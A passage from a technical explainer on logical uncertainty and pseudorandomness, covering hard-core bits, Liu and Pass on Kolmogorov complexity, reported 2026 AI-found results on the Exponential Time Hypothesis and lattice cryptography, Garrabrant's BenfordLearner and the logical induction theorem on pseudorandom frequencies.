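and the guesses are right with probability at least 1/2 + δ. A forecaster with a score of 0.24 would give a guesser that is right at least 51% of the time.

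The guesses need to be random. A forecaster that is off by 0.51 on nine questions out of ten and exactly right on the tenth has a Brier score of 0.234. Rounding its forecasts to 0 or 1 gives the right answer only 10% of the time, while guessing 1 with probability equal to the forecast gives the right answer 54% of the time.

Conversely, a forecaster who guesses the bit correctly with probability 1/2 + γ can assign probability 1/2 + γ to the guessed value and get an expected squared error of 1/4 − γ². The advantage in guessing is therefore negligible exactly when the advantage in squared error is. For hard-core bits, the constant 1/2 is thus an optimal polynomial-time estimator, because no polynomial-time forecaster has an average squared error lower by more than a negligible amount.

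Events with probability p, such as the ten-bit blocks below 308, need a slightly different argument. A tester runs the forecaster on the earlier bits of a string to get a probability q for the event in the next block, then accepts with probability equal to the squared error of q. If the string consists of coin tosses, the expected squared error is at least p(1 − p). If the forecaster's expected squared error on the generator's output is p(1 − p) − δ, the tester distinguishes that output from coin tosses with an advantage of at least δ. Therefore, no polynomial-time forecaster without the seed can beat a constant forecast of p by more than a negligible amount on blocks from a pseudorandom generator.

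### Liu and Pass on one-way functions and short descriptions

*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass, 2020) connects one-way functions to the problem of finding patterns in strings. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. No algorithm can compute this for every string, so Liu and Pass used the time-bounded version K^t(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, but fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

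Liu and Pass proved that, for any polynomial t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n with ε > 0, one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard on average. This means that for some polynomial p(n), no polynomial-time algorithm computes K^t correctly on more than a fraction 1 − 1/p(n) of the n-bit strings. Only computing the exact value can be hard, because K^t is close to n for nearly every string and is therefore easy to approximate.

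One half of the proof builds a one-way function from the hardness of K^t. The function takes a length and a program of that length, and returns the length together with whatever the program prints within the time limit. Someone who could usually invert it could look for a program of length 1 that prints a string x, then one of length 2, and so on. The length of the first program found would be K^t(x).

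For the other half, a one-way function gives a pseudorandom generator. Each output has a short description, consisting of the generator and the seed, which a random string almost certainly lacks. An algorithm for K^t would therefore distinguish the outputs from random strings. But the algorithm may be wrong on a small share of strings, and an ordinary generator's outputs are so rare that they could all be among the errors. Liu and Pass solved this by constructing a generator whose outputs are spread over a large enough share of all strings.

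Their theorem is about an average over all strings of a given length, so it has no direct consequence for a particular sequence such as the digits of pi. A short program can print the first million digits of pi, so they are highly patterned by the measure K^t if t allows enough time to compute them.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Whether one-way functions exist was still an open question in December 2026, but that autumn's results ruled out some of the stronger assumptions that cryptographers and complexity theorists had made. The best known was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n variables to "true" or "false" to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The hypothesis is that, for some positive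 constant c, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. As of August 2026, *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026) listed a record of about 1.307^n steps.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm, found by its AI, that refutes the hypothesis. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, gives its running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* says the algorithm counts all the solutions exactly, uses only polynomial memory, and also handles conditions with any other fixed number of variables. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the version OpenAI had a computer check has a slightly weaker time bound that still refutes the hypothesis. According to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za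 głowy*, Anthropic's AI found an almost identical proof on 16 October, the same day as OpenAI's. Fortnow and Gasarch's blog *Computational Complexity* (2026) covered the result as "The Exponential Time Refutation" the week OpenAI published it.

The new running time is still far longer than polynomial, so P versus NP remains open. The table compares other rates of growth with Aaronson's rough formula, taken literally and using natural logarithms.

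| Number of steps | n = 1,000 | n = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| n^10, a polynomial | 10^30 | 10^90 |
| 2^((log2 n)²), quasi-polynomial | 10^30 | 10^269 |
| 2^√n | 10^9.5 | 10^9,519 |
| exp(n/√log n), the new 3-SAT algorithm | 10^165 | 10^95,400,000 |
| 1.307^n, the earlier record | 10^116 | 10^116,000,000 |

On these figures, the new algorithm overtakes the old record only above about 1.1 million variables, where both need more than 10^130,000 steps.

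The refutation rules out exponential security for one kind of generator. Goldreich proposed in 2000 that a function could be one-way even if each output bit depended on only a small, fixed number of input bits. Generators of this kind are very fast, but finding a seed that produces a given output means satisfying a list of conditions that each involve only a few seed bits. The new algorithm solves such problems, and it finds the seed in fewer than 2^(cn) steps for every positive c, once n is large enough. Before October, someone could still have hoped that attacking a well-chosen generator of this kind would always take at least 2^(cn) steps for some positive c.

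The loss is smaller for more complicated generators. Writing one as a 3-SAT problem takes roughly one new variable per elementary operation. If the number of operations grows like n√log n or faster, the algorithm is no longer clearly faster than trying all 2^n seeds. Even with the refutation, there could still be generators that resist every attack of 2^√n steps, or even 2^(n^0.99). This is much more than the definition of a pseudorandom generator requires, which is only that it withstand polynomial-time testers.

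Even a proof of the hypothesis would not have established that generators exist, because the hypothesis concerned the hardest 3-SAT instances, while a generator needs a problem that is hard for nearly every random seed. Nobody knows how to derive such average-case hardness from P ≠ NP either.

### The attacks on lattice problems

A month later, cryptographers had to reconsider learning with errors (LWE), one of the main candidates for a problem that even quantum computers cannot solve. The solver has to find a secret list of numbers from many equations, each slightly wrong. The problem is equivalent to a question about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In plain LWE, the coefficients of the equations are independent random numbers. The structured versions, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, generate many equations from a few coefficients in a regular way, which makes keys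 shorter. Two American standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on Module-LWE and related problems.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattices by an unreleased Claude model. The main one presents a quantum algorithm that solves some structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. According to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption That Protects* (2026), the algorithm is much slower than existing attacks for keys of realistic size. The result reduced Anthropic's long-term confidence in structured lattices, but the other three papers increased its confidence in unstructured ones.

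The Cryptography Incident Review Group reached a similar assessment. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes the group as 21 independent cryptographers, and the newsletter thezvi quotes its statement. Anthropic had told the group that it found no better attack on any mainstream lattice system using ordinary computers, or on the unstructured ones using quantum computers. The group took this as meaningful evidence for the security of the unstructured systems.

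According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026), the quantum attack gains its advantage only as the degree of the underlying ring grows. The degree measures the size of each structured block of equations. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep it at 256 and add more blocks for higher security. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would not come close to breaking their smallest versions. The article also mentions separate attacks for ordinary computers, which build on the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and take slightly less than exponential time on structured lattices.

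An examiner who wanted hard-core bits that a quantum forecaster couldn't guess would now have reason to prefer plain LWE. RSA, the widely used system based on factoring, wouldn't work for this because a large quantum computer could break it. The lattice results don't affect RSA's security against ordinary computers, as NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) notes. Google published a new factoring algorithm five days before the lattice papers came out. Aaronson considers it an important theoretical result with no practical use for breaking encryption, according to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos que afectarían* (2026).

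Many practical generators use the cipher AES instead. They encrypt the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on under a secret key, which serves as the seed. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Mythos improved an attack on a weakened version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* also reports that Mythos took 60 hours to halve the effective key strength of HAWK, a signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. Neither result breaks full AES, and the cryptographer Matthew Green judged the two very different in quality in Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026).

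The published attacks may not be the strongest. In early December, according to thezvi, the US National Security Agency and a group of large companies urged everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography because of further discoveries at OpenAI and Anthropic that neither company had published. This is a reason for caution about any particular generator, but it is weaker evidence against generators in general, since an attack on one scheme does not break the others. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* that even if P were proved equal to NP, the effect on cryptography would depend on how efficient the algorithms were. A method that took n^1000 steps would end pseudorandomness as Yao defined it but still be useless against a real cipher.

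Willison (2026) quotes Green on two ways the search for new public-key systems could fail. AI might undermine all the hard problems, or we might live in "Minicrypt", Impagliazzo's name for a world that has one-way functions but no public-key encryption. Minicrypt would be good enough for testing bounded reasoners. Moni Naor showed in 1991 how to use any one-way function to hide a bit in a published string so that nobody can efficiently guess the bit and, except with negligible probability, the string is consistent with only one value. Whether the hidden bit is a 1 is then a suitable test question, even if no one-way permutation exists.

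The Benford test doesn't depend on any of these assumptions. Its selection rules may run for up to 3↑^k N steps, which is enough to break any generator written out in a question by trying every seed. Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis would therefore give them no new way to find the first digit of 3↑^n 3. The long failure to break AES is also no evidence that those digits have no pattern.

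## Learning the frequency: one algorithm that fails and one that passes

A program that prints log10(2) passes the Benford test only because its programmer worked out the answer beforehand. To pass the generalized test, a program has to find the frequency of every irreducible pattern from the sentences it has had time to solve. In 2015 Scott Garrabrant, the lead author of the paper on the test, described two algorithms for this in the blog series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*. One samples short programs that have made no mistakes so far, and it likely gives wrong probabilities. The other compares how often sentences in different classes are true, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that it passes the test.

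### Sampling programs with a perfect record

The sampler is a time-limited version of a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. That method considers all programs that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) notes that it predicts as well as any computable predictor, up to a constant amount of error, but that no program can carry it out. The method also has no time limit, so if it were applied to the truth of mathematical sentences, it would favour a program that searches for proofs, which is accurate but far too slow.

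To answer question N in limited time, the sampler takes these steps:

1. Compute the true answers to the first n questions, where n is as large as the time limit allows but much smaller than N.
2. Draw a program at random, with short programs much more likely than long ones. Draw a time allowance for it too, with small allowances more likely than large ones. The program may toss coins.
3. Run the program on the first n questions. If it gets any of them wrong, discard it and draw another.
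4. Print the surviving program's answer to question N.

The sampler's probability for a sentence is the chance that it prints a 1.

Garrabrant expected this to work because better answers to the Benford sentences should eventually make up for a longer program. Suppose one program tosses a fair coin for each Benford sentence, and a second is identical except that it answers 1 to those sentences with probability 0.301. On average, each further Benford sentence multiplies the second program's relative chance of a perfect record by about 1.08. If the change adds 100 bits, and each bit halves the chance of drawing a program, the better answers make up for the extra length after about 850 sentences. The sampler penalises length more heavily than this, but the penalty is fixed, so the growing advantage eventually outweighs it.

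According to the post, the sampler does pass the weak Benford test, in which only the Benford sentences count. One reader doubted even this, because a different bad program might lead at each stage. Garrabrant replied that a single program could then draw at random from these programs and do better than the Benford frequencies allow, which would contradict the assumption that the digits are pseudorandom. He had not yet written up the full proof.

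### Answers that match earlier guesses

The full test covers all sentences, and some of them are linked. Let A(n) be the nth Ackermann number, as used in the series. The sentence "the first digit of A(n) is a 1 if and only if the first digit of A(A(n)) is a 1" is true if both numbers begin with a 1 or neither does, so its probability should be 0.30103² + 0.69897², or about 0.579.

Garrabrant's example depends on the order of the questions. The linked sentence comes up early, when no program has time to compute either digit. The sentence "the first digit of A(A(n)) is a 1" comes up so much later that programs can compute the first digit of A(n), but not the first digit of A(A(n)).

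If the first digit of A(n) is a 1, the linked sentence and the sentence about A(A(n)) are either both true or both false. A program that gave them different answers has then made a mistake, and the sampler will discard that program once it has time to check. The table compares two programs. One guesses the later answer afresh, with a 0.301 probability of a 1, and the other copies its earlier answer to the linked sentence.

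| Does A(A(n)) begin with a 1? | Chance that both answers are right, guessing afresh | Chance that both answers are right, copying |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.174 | 0.579 |
| No | 0.294 | 0.421 |

Copying is better in both cases. If A(n) does not begin with a 1, reversing the earlier answer has the same advantage. On average, each linked pair multiplies the relative chance of a perfect record by about 1.84, so after many pairs nearly all the surviving programs copy or reverse their earlier answers. The sampler then gives "A(A(n)) begins with a 1" a probability of 0.579 or 0.421 depending on the first digit of A(n), although that digit doesn't help predict whether the statement is true. This adds about 0.033 to the average Brier score, nearly as much as always answering 1/2 would.

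When the first digit of A(n) becomes known, a reasoner should change the probability it assigns to the linked sentence. The sampled programs cannot do this because they have already output an answer for that sentence. They can keep a perfect record only by making the new answer consistent with the old one.

Abram Demski, a co-author of the 2015 paper, objected that the example might not work as stated. Programs do better if they can look up their earlier guesses, and the original list also contains the sentence "the first digit of A(n) is a 1". A program could answer "true" to the linked sentence with probability 0.301 if it had answered "true" to that sentence, and with probability 0.699 if it had answered "false". Across all programs, the linked sentence would still get a probability of 0.579. If A(n) turned out to begin with a 1, only programs that had answered "true" to the sentence about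 A(n) would remain. Since 30.1% of them would have answered "true" to the linked sentence, copying would give the correct probability for A(A(n)).

Garrabrant accepted that the example relied on an unjustified assumption, and repaired it by removing the separate sentences about A(n) from the list, so that the programs have no earlier guess about A(n) to build on. Demski agreed that this version works and set out the argument in more detail, but noted that it was still not a proof. Garrabrant had no proof that the sampler fails on the full list either, but he saw no reason for it to do better there, since it works the same way whatever the questions are. He also believed that the failure extends to any method that scores programs by their number of correct answers and samples them by score and simplicity.

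A month later, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* gave a cleaner example. Suppose the bit f(n) takes 2^n steps to compute, and no faster program can distinguish these bits from tosses of a coin that gives a 1 with probability 1/3. The sampler has to predict a sequence whose even positions hold f itself. Position 2k + 1 holds a 1 if exactly one of f(2k + 1) and f(10^k) is a 1. For example, position 7 combines f(7) with f(1,000), and position 1,000 holds f(1,000). The sampled programs may take n² steps at position n.

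At position 7, a program has 49 steps, too few to compute f(7), which takes 128. The right probability of a 1 there is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. At position 1,000 it has a million steps, which is plenty for f(7) but far too few for f(1,000), so the right probability is 1/3. But programs that copy or reverse their answer from position 7 are more likely to have a perfect record, so the sampler's probabilities at the powers of ten switch between 4/9 and 5/9 and never settle at 1/3. Demski's objection does not apply, because f(7) never appears by itself in the sequence.

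### Delayed answers

Garrabrant tried several repairs. *Fixing Resource Bounded Solomonoff Induction Draft* checks programs on only a few widely spaced questions. By the time a program reaches one of these questions, it can compute the true answers to all the earlier ones, so its old guesses are of no use. The questions have to be chosen partly at random, because otherwise a program could recognise those that will never be checked and answer them badly. The draft marks one step of its proof as wrong and notes that training on so few questions would make learning even slower. Another post in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* proposes rebuilding all the guesses for each new question, with the same computing time for each guess, but reports no positive results.

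Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, studied the problem of late answers with real coin tosses. In their example, a forecaster predicts one fair coin once, the next 10 times, the one after that 100 times, and so on, and learns each result only after making all the predictions about that coin. The best forecast is always 1/2, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who always forecasts heads with certainty scores 0 for heads and 1 for tails. The latest coin accounts for more than nine tenths of the predictions so far, so whenever it lands heads, the gambler's average score falls below 0.1. This happens about half the time, so the forecasters' total scores never reveal which one is better, however long the experiment runs.

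Their algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on questions where they disagree, and only on a series in which the answer to each question arrives before the next question, so a forecaster that gambles has to be lucky many separate times. If one of the forecasters gives the true probabilities on some subsequence, EvOp's forecasts converge to those probabilities on that subsequence. But the series can be extremely sparse, and Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor could give only very weak bounds on how long convergence takes.

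The prediction problem gets harder the longer the answers take to arrive. *Bounded Solomonoff Induction* describes three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, each answer becomes computable before the next question, and the problem is almost completely solved. At the second, which includes the examples above, every answer arrives eventually but may come many questions later, and the problem is much harder. At the hardest, some answers never arrive, as with mathematical sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. The algorithm that passes the Benford test was designed for the second level but also turned out to work at the third.

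### How BenfordLearner chooses a probability

Garrabrant and colleagues call this algorithm A_{L,T}, where L is a program that searches for a proof or refutation of a sentence and T is the time bound. The blog series calls it BenfordLearner. The algorithm gives each possible probability a penalty and returns the probability with the smallest penalty.

The penalty depends on two programs. Program X proposes a reference class for sentence N, and program Y picks out a subset of that class. Both programs must have fewer than log N bits and must accept N itself within T(N) steps. BenfordLearner goes through the sentences up to number N that both programs accept, in order, and runs L on each for T(N) steps. It stops at the first one that L cannot settle. If it has then solved Q sentences and a share F of them are true, the penalty for probability P is

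B_N(X,Y,P) = max( K(X), |F − P| × √Q / (K(Y) × √(log log Q)) ),

where K(X) and K(Y) are the lengths of the programs in bits.

The first term penalises complicated reference classes. The second term is large when the observed share F is far from P. It has the same form as the bound in the definition of an irreducible pattern, so a long program Y needs more evidence than a short one to count against P.

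BenfordLearner tries P = 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1, and combines the penalties for each P as follows:

1. For each Y, find the X with the smallest penalty.
2. Take the largest of these smallest penalties over all Y.
3. Return the P for which this number is smallest.

In symbols, it minimises over P the maximum over Y of the minimum over X of B_N(X,Y,P).

For example, suppose there are only two programs. A 5-bit program accepts a broad class of sentences, half of which are true. A 12-bit program accepts a narrow class within that one, 30% of which are true. Sentence N belongs to both classes, and either program can act as X or Y. The broad class always has 100 times as many solved examples as the narrow one.

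| Solved examples in the narrow class | Penalty for P = 0.5 | Penalty for P = 0.3 | BenfordLearner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10.3 | 12 | about 0.49 |
| 100 million | 97.6 | 12 | about 0.29 |

The penalty of 12 for P = 0.3 is the length of the narrow program. That program is the best X when Y is the broad program, because an X that accepts the whole broad class gets a huge penalty, since half its sentences are true. The penalty for P = 0.5 comes from taking the narrow program as Y, which restricts the count to sentences that are true only 30% of the time. After a million examples, this evidence does not yet outweigh the length of the longer program. After about 1.5 million it does, and the answer jumps from near 0.5 to near 0.3. The table shows 0.29 because every P within about 0.01 of 0.3 has the same penalty, and BenfordLearner keeps the first one it tries. This range shrinks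 with more examples.

Programs that recognise a mathematical pattern would be much longer than 12 bits. The number of examples needed grows roughly as the fourth power of the program's length, so a 2,000-bit program would need more than a quadrillion.

### Why it passes

Let S be an irreducible pattern with probability p, and let Z be a program that recognises it. The proof uses two lemmas, and Z has a different role in each.

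By the first lemma, for every N in S, some P close to p has a penalty below a constant C that does not depend on N. In the proof, P is p rounded down to a multiple of 1/N, and X is Z. Every Y then selects sentences from S by a fast rule, so the second term of the penalty for p is below the pattern's constant c, by the bound in the definition of an irreducible pattern. Rounding adds at most K(Z), so C = K(Z) + c is large enough.

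The second lemma says that for any C and any ε > 0, once N is large enough, a P whose penalty with Y = Z is below C must lie within ε of p. The penalty is never less than K(X), so only programs X with fewer than C bits can keep it below C, and there are finitely many of these. With Z as Y, each of them selects a subset of S. If the subset is finite, X does not accept N once N is large enough, so it drops out. If the subset is infinite, the number of solved examples Q grows without limit as N grows, because every sentence in S is decidable. The penalty for a P at least ε away from p is at least

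ε × √Q / (K(Z) × √(log log Q)) − c,

which eventually exceeds C for each of these programs.

By the first lemma, the P that BenfordLearner chooses has a penalty below C, so by the second lemma it is close to p when N is large. BenfordLearner's answers on S therefore tend to p, and it passes the generalized Benford test. If the Benford sentences are an irreducible pattern, it also passes the original test, although Benford's law is not written into its code. The proof gives no way to calculate c, so we cannot use it to work out how large N has to be.

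### How slowly it learns

BenfordLearner tries about N values of P and fewer than N programs in each of the roles X and Y. For each combination it goes through up to N sentences, so it runs about N⁴ simulations. Simulating T(N) steps takes time proportional to T(N) × log T(N), so the total running time is O(T(N) × N⁴ × log T(N)). With T(N) = N² and N = 1,000, and ignoring constant factors, this is about 10^19 steps, or more than 400 years at a billion steps per second. At N = 1,000 it considers only programs with fewer than ten bits, and it would not try a 2,000-bit program until N exceeded 2^2000.

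Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is too slow to be useful in practice. They meant it to show that a program can pass the test at all.

Learning from the Benford sentences is slower still, because so few of them can be solved. Suppose T(N) is 3↑↑N, a tower of N threes. Since 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, BenfordLearner can find its first digit once N reaches about 7.6 trillion. Solving the next Benford sentence requires an N far larger than 3↑↑↑3, and solving a hundred of them requires an N greater than 3↑^99 3. The number of solved examples therefore grows about as slowly as the inverse of the up-arrow function, and is at most three for any N that someone could write out in decimal.

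If BenfordLearner needed a quadrillion solved Benford sentences, N would have to exceed a number written as two threes with about a quadrillion arrows between them. Broadening the reference class does not easily solve this problem. The class of all sentences saying that some power of 3 begins with a 1 contains many easy examples, but it also contains the sentence about 3↑↑↑3. That sentence is short, so it comes early in the list, and BenfordLearner stops counting there until it can solve the sentence.

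### Stopping at the first undecided sentence

Solved sentences that come after an unsolved one are ignored, despite the lost data, because they may be a biased sample. The time needed to settle a sentence can depend on whether it is true. For example, if an equation has a solution in whole numbers, substituting the solution is enough to prove that it has one, but proving that an equation has no such solution can require a long general argument.

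Suppose half of 1,000 such claims are true, and L has settled all the true ones but only the false ones among the first 200. Counting every solved claim would give about 500 true and 100 false, or 83% true. BenfordLearner stops at the first unsolved claim, just after position 200, and gets a share close to 50%. L's speed determines where the count stops, but this doesn't matter because the bound in the definition of an irreducible pattern holds for every initial stretch of the selected sentences.

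However, a single undecidable sentence can make a reference class useless. L never settles it, so BenfordLearner never counts any sentence after it. The proof still works because an irreducible pattern contains only decidable sentences, but in a mixed class BenfordLearner may ignore a very clear regularity. *Benford Test with Gaps* also suggests that the stopping rule hindered attempts to make such algorithms coherent.

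### The Benford test with gaps

That post proposes a test for patterns that include undecidable sentences. In a (p,q)-irreducible pattern, a share p of the sentences can be proved, a share q can be refuted, and the rest are undecidable. Fast programs cannot distinguish the three kinds. A program passes the Benford test with gaps if its probabilities on every such pattern get arbitrarily close to the interval from p to 1 − q. Here p is the share of true sentences if all the undecidable ones are counted as false, and 1 − q is the share if they are all counted as true. The post's author knew of no algorithm that passed.

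A more demanding test would require the probabilities to tend to p/(p + q), the share of true sentences among the decidable ones. No program M can do this for all patterns, as the following argument shows:

1. Start with a pattern in which a third of the sentences are provable, a third refutable and a third undecidable. The required limit is 1/2.
2. To the nth sentence, if it is undecidable, add the words "or M gives a probability below 3/5 to at least n sentences in this pattern". Assume that the sentence stays undecidable if the added claim is false.
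3. Suppose M gives probabilities below 3/5 only finitely often. Then only finitely many of the added claims are true, and the required limit is still 1/2. But if M's probabilities tended to 1/2, they would be below 3/5 infinitely often, which is a contradiction.
4. So M must give probabilities below 3/5 infinitely often. Then all the added claims are true, and running M for long enough proves each of them. Two thirds of the sentences are now true and one third false, so the required limit is 2/3. Probabilities that fall below 3/5 infinitely often cannot tend to 2/3.

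The test with gaps avoids this contradiction. If M's probabilities tend to 2/3, they are below 3/5 only finitely often, so the undecidable third remains. The permitted interval is then 1/3 to 2/3, and the limit of 2/3 is its upper endpoint.

### Two open questions from 2015

The generalized Benford test does not cover undecidable sentences, so passing it does not ensure that a program's probabilities for them are sensible or even stable. To study this, Garrabrant and colleagues took a sentence ψ and repeatedly added "not not" to it, producing an infinite chain of equivalent sentences in which later ones get more computing time. If ψ is provable, the chain is an irreducible pattern with probability 1, so BenfordLearner's answers tend to 1, and if ψ is refutable, they tend to 0. If ψ is undecidable, it is not clear that they converge.

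The 2015 paper ended with two questions:

- Is there a program that passes the generalized Benford test and whose probabilities converge along the chain of every sentence?
- Is there such a program for which these limits are also coherent, so that they obey the probability axioms?

Researchers already knew of programs whose probabilities converge to a coherent assignment. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* explains why we cannot simply combine one of them with BenfordLearner. Passing the Benford test depends only on the probabilities of decidable sentences, and getting the remaining limits right depends only on those of undecidable ones. These requirements are compatible, but no program can always determine whether a sentence is decidable, so a combined program could not always select the right method.

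Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues made progress on coherence with an algorithm they presented in *Inductive Coherence* (2016). Suppose a fast program lists groups of three sentences, and exactly one sentence in each group is provably true. The algorithm's probabilities for the three eventually add up to nearly 1, even when the proofs are far too long to find. The limits of its probabilities for individual sentences are also coherent. But they had no reason to expect it to give a probability of 1/10 to a 7 in a distant place of pi, and they did not yet know how to reconcile their approach with the one behind BenfordLearner. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had supported both lines of work, described the remaining task as finding one set of methods for both problems in *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (April 2016).

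According to Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, he noticed in February 2016 that the Benford test and coherence in the limit were both special cases of a single condition on gamblers who can see a reasoner's probabilities. The logical inductors that he and his colleagues built on this idea are coherent in the limit and learn the frequencies of pseudorandom sequences.

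## Logical inductors and optimal estimators on pseudorandom sentences

A logical inductor learns frequencies by offering bets at its own probabilities. An optimal polynomial-time estimator has the lowest average error that a fast program can reach on questions drawn at random. Both ideas date from 2016. They both lead to a probability of 1/10 that a sufficiently distant digit of pi is 7, but they rest on different assumptions and allow different exceptions.

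### Prices, traders and exploitation

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al.) treats a reasoner's probability for a sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner posts a price P_n(φ) for each sentence φ and must buy or sell as many shares as anyone wants at that price. Meanwhile, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences. By day n the list might contain, for example, every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

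A trader is a program that produces its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. The orders can depend on all prices through day n, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price can change an order only slightly. Without this restriction, there might be no workable price for a sentence like "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". A trader that bought it at any price below 50 cents and sold it at any other price would always profit.

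Each day, we value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values consistent with the sentences the prover has listed by then. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover lists the sentence on day 100, the trader has never risked more than $50, and from then on its holdings gain 50 cents a day without limit.

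A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose shares in two sentences cost 20 and 30 cents, and the prover has shown that at least one of the sentences is true. Ten shares of each together cost $5 and are certain to be worth at least $10, even if the prover never settles either sentence.

A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader can exploit it by winning an unlimited amount while risking a limited one. This criterion is weaker than the Dutch book requirement because it doesn't rule out slower betting strategies or ones whose winnings are limited. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents the criterion as an answer to the problem of logical uncertainty.

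Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every such theorem prover. Each day, their algorithm combines the orders of a growing number of traders, each limited by a budget, then searches for prices at which the combined order can gain almost nothing. Such prices always exist because the orders vary continuously with the prices.

### The theorem on pseudorandom frequencies

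The theorem uses weightings in place of selection rules. A weighting gives the ith sentence a weight w_i between 0 and 1, which we can think of as the number of shares a trader buys. The weighting is divergent if its weights add up to infinity. It is generable from the market if a polynomial-time program can write out each w_i as a continuous formula in the prices up to day i.

Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on be decidable sentences that a program can list in polynomial time, and let t_i be 1 if φ_i is provable and 0 if it is not. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if every divergent weighting that is generable from the market satisfies

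(w_1 t_1 + … + w_n t_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n) → p as n → ∞.

The theorem states that if the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p in this sense, then P_n(φ_n) → p.

The Benford sentences are easy to list, so if they are pseudorandom with frequency log10(2), a logical inductor's price for the nth one on day n tends to log10(2), about 0.30103. This pseudorandomness condition is looser than irreducibility in that it sets no rate at which the shares of true sentences must converge. It is stricter in that its weightings can use the market's prices, while irreducibility's selection rules receive only the sentence.

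The proof supposes that the prices do not tend to p and constructs a trader that exploits them. For some ε > 0, the price of φ_n on day n must then be below p − ε infinitely often or above p + ε infinitely often. In the first case, the trader works like this:

1. On day n it looks at the price of φ_n. At p − ε or less, it buys its full allowance of shares. At p − ε/2 or more, it buys nothing. In between, the amount falls steadily, which keeps the strategy continuous.
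2. Its allowance is one share minus the shares it already holds in unsettled sentences. Finding out whether the prover has settled a sentence can take a long time, so the trader limits each check on day n to n steps and counts a share as open until a check succeeds. Every sentence is decidable, so some check eventually does.
3. Its total purchases grow without limit. If they did not, there would be a day after which it bought less than half a share in all. Once the prover had settled its earlier purchases, its allowance would always be more than half a share, and it would spend all of that the next time the price fell below p − ε. This is a contradiction.
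4. The purchases therefore form a divergent weighting, and the trader computed them from the market's prices. Since the sequence is pseudorandom, the fraction of these shares that pay out tends to p, so it eventually stays above p − ε/4. Each share cost at most p − ε/2. Allowing $1 for open shares, the trader is ahead by at least ε/4 per share bought, minus $1.

The trader's possible loss is bounded but its gain is not, so it exploits the market, which cannot happen if the market is a logical inductor. If the price is above p + ε infinitely often, a similar trader exploits the market by selling.

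For the sentence that a distant digit of pi is 7, p is 0.1. With ε = 0.04, the trader buys its full allowance at 6 cents or less and nothing at 8 cents or more. Eventually at least 9% of its shares pay out, so it makes an average of at least one cent per share without predicting any digit.

The theorem also covers sequences in which every sentence is true, since these are pseudorandom with frequency 1. The price on day n of "the last digit of 3↑^n 3 is a 7" therefore tends to $1, even if the prover needs far longer than n days to reach it.

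### Why the example uses Ackermann-sized positions

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the sentences "the Ack(n, n)th digit of pi is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows about as fast as the up-arrow numbers. The simpler sequence "the nth digit of pi is a 7" is also too easy here, because a trader can compute the nth digit on day n, which forces the prices towards 1 and 0.

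No known polynomial-time method computes digit number 10^n, but the inductor has more time than its traders. If it could compute the digit and let the result affect its price, a weighting that depended on the price could pick out the 7s, and the sequence would not be pseudorandom. Garrabrant and colleagues say informally that the sequence must look random to every reasoner with the same running time as the inductor. Sentences about digit number Ack(n, n) stay short, but Ack(n, n) eventually exceeds every bound of the form 3↑^k n, so an inductor that runs within any such bound has no known way to compute these digits in time.

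### Answers that arrive late

After the trader in the proof spends its full allowance on one of these sentences, it may have to wait until roughly day Ack(n, n) for the prover to settle the sentence before it can buy again.

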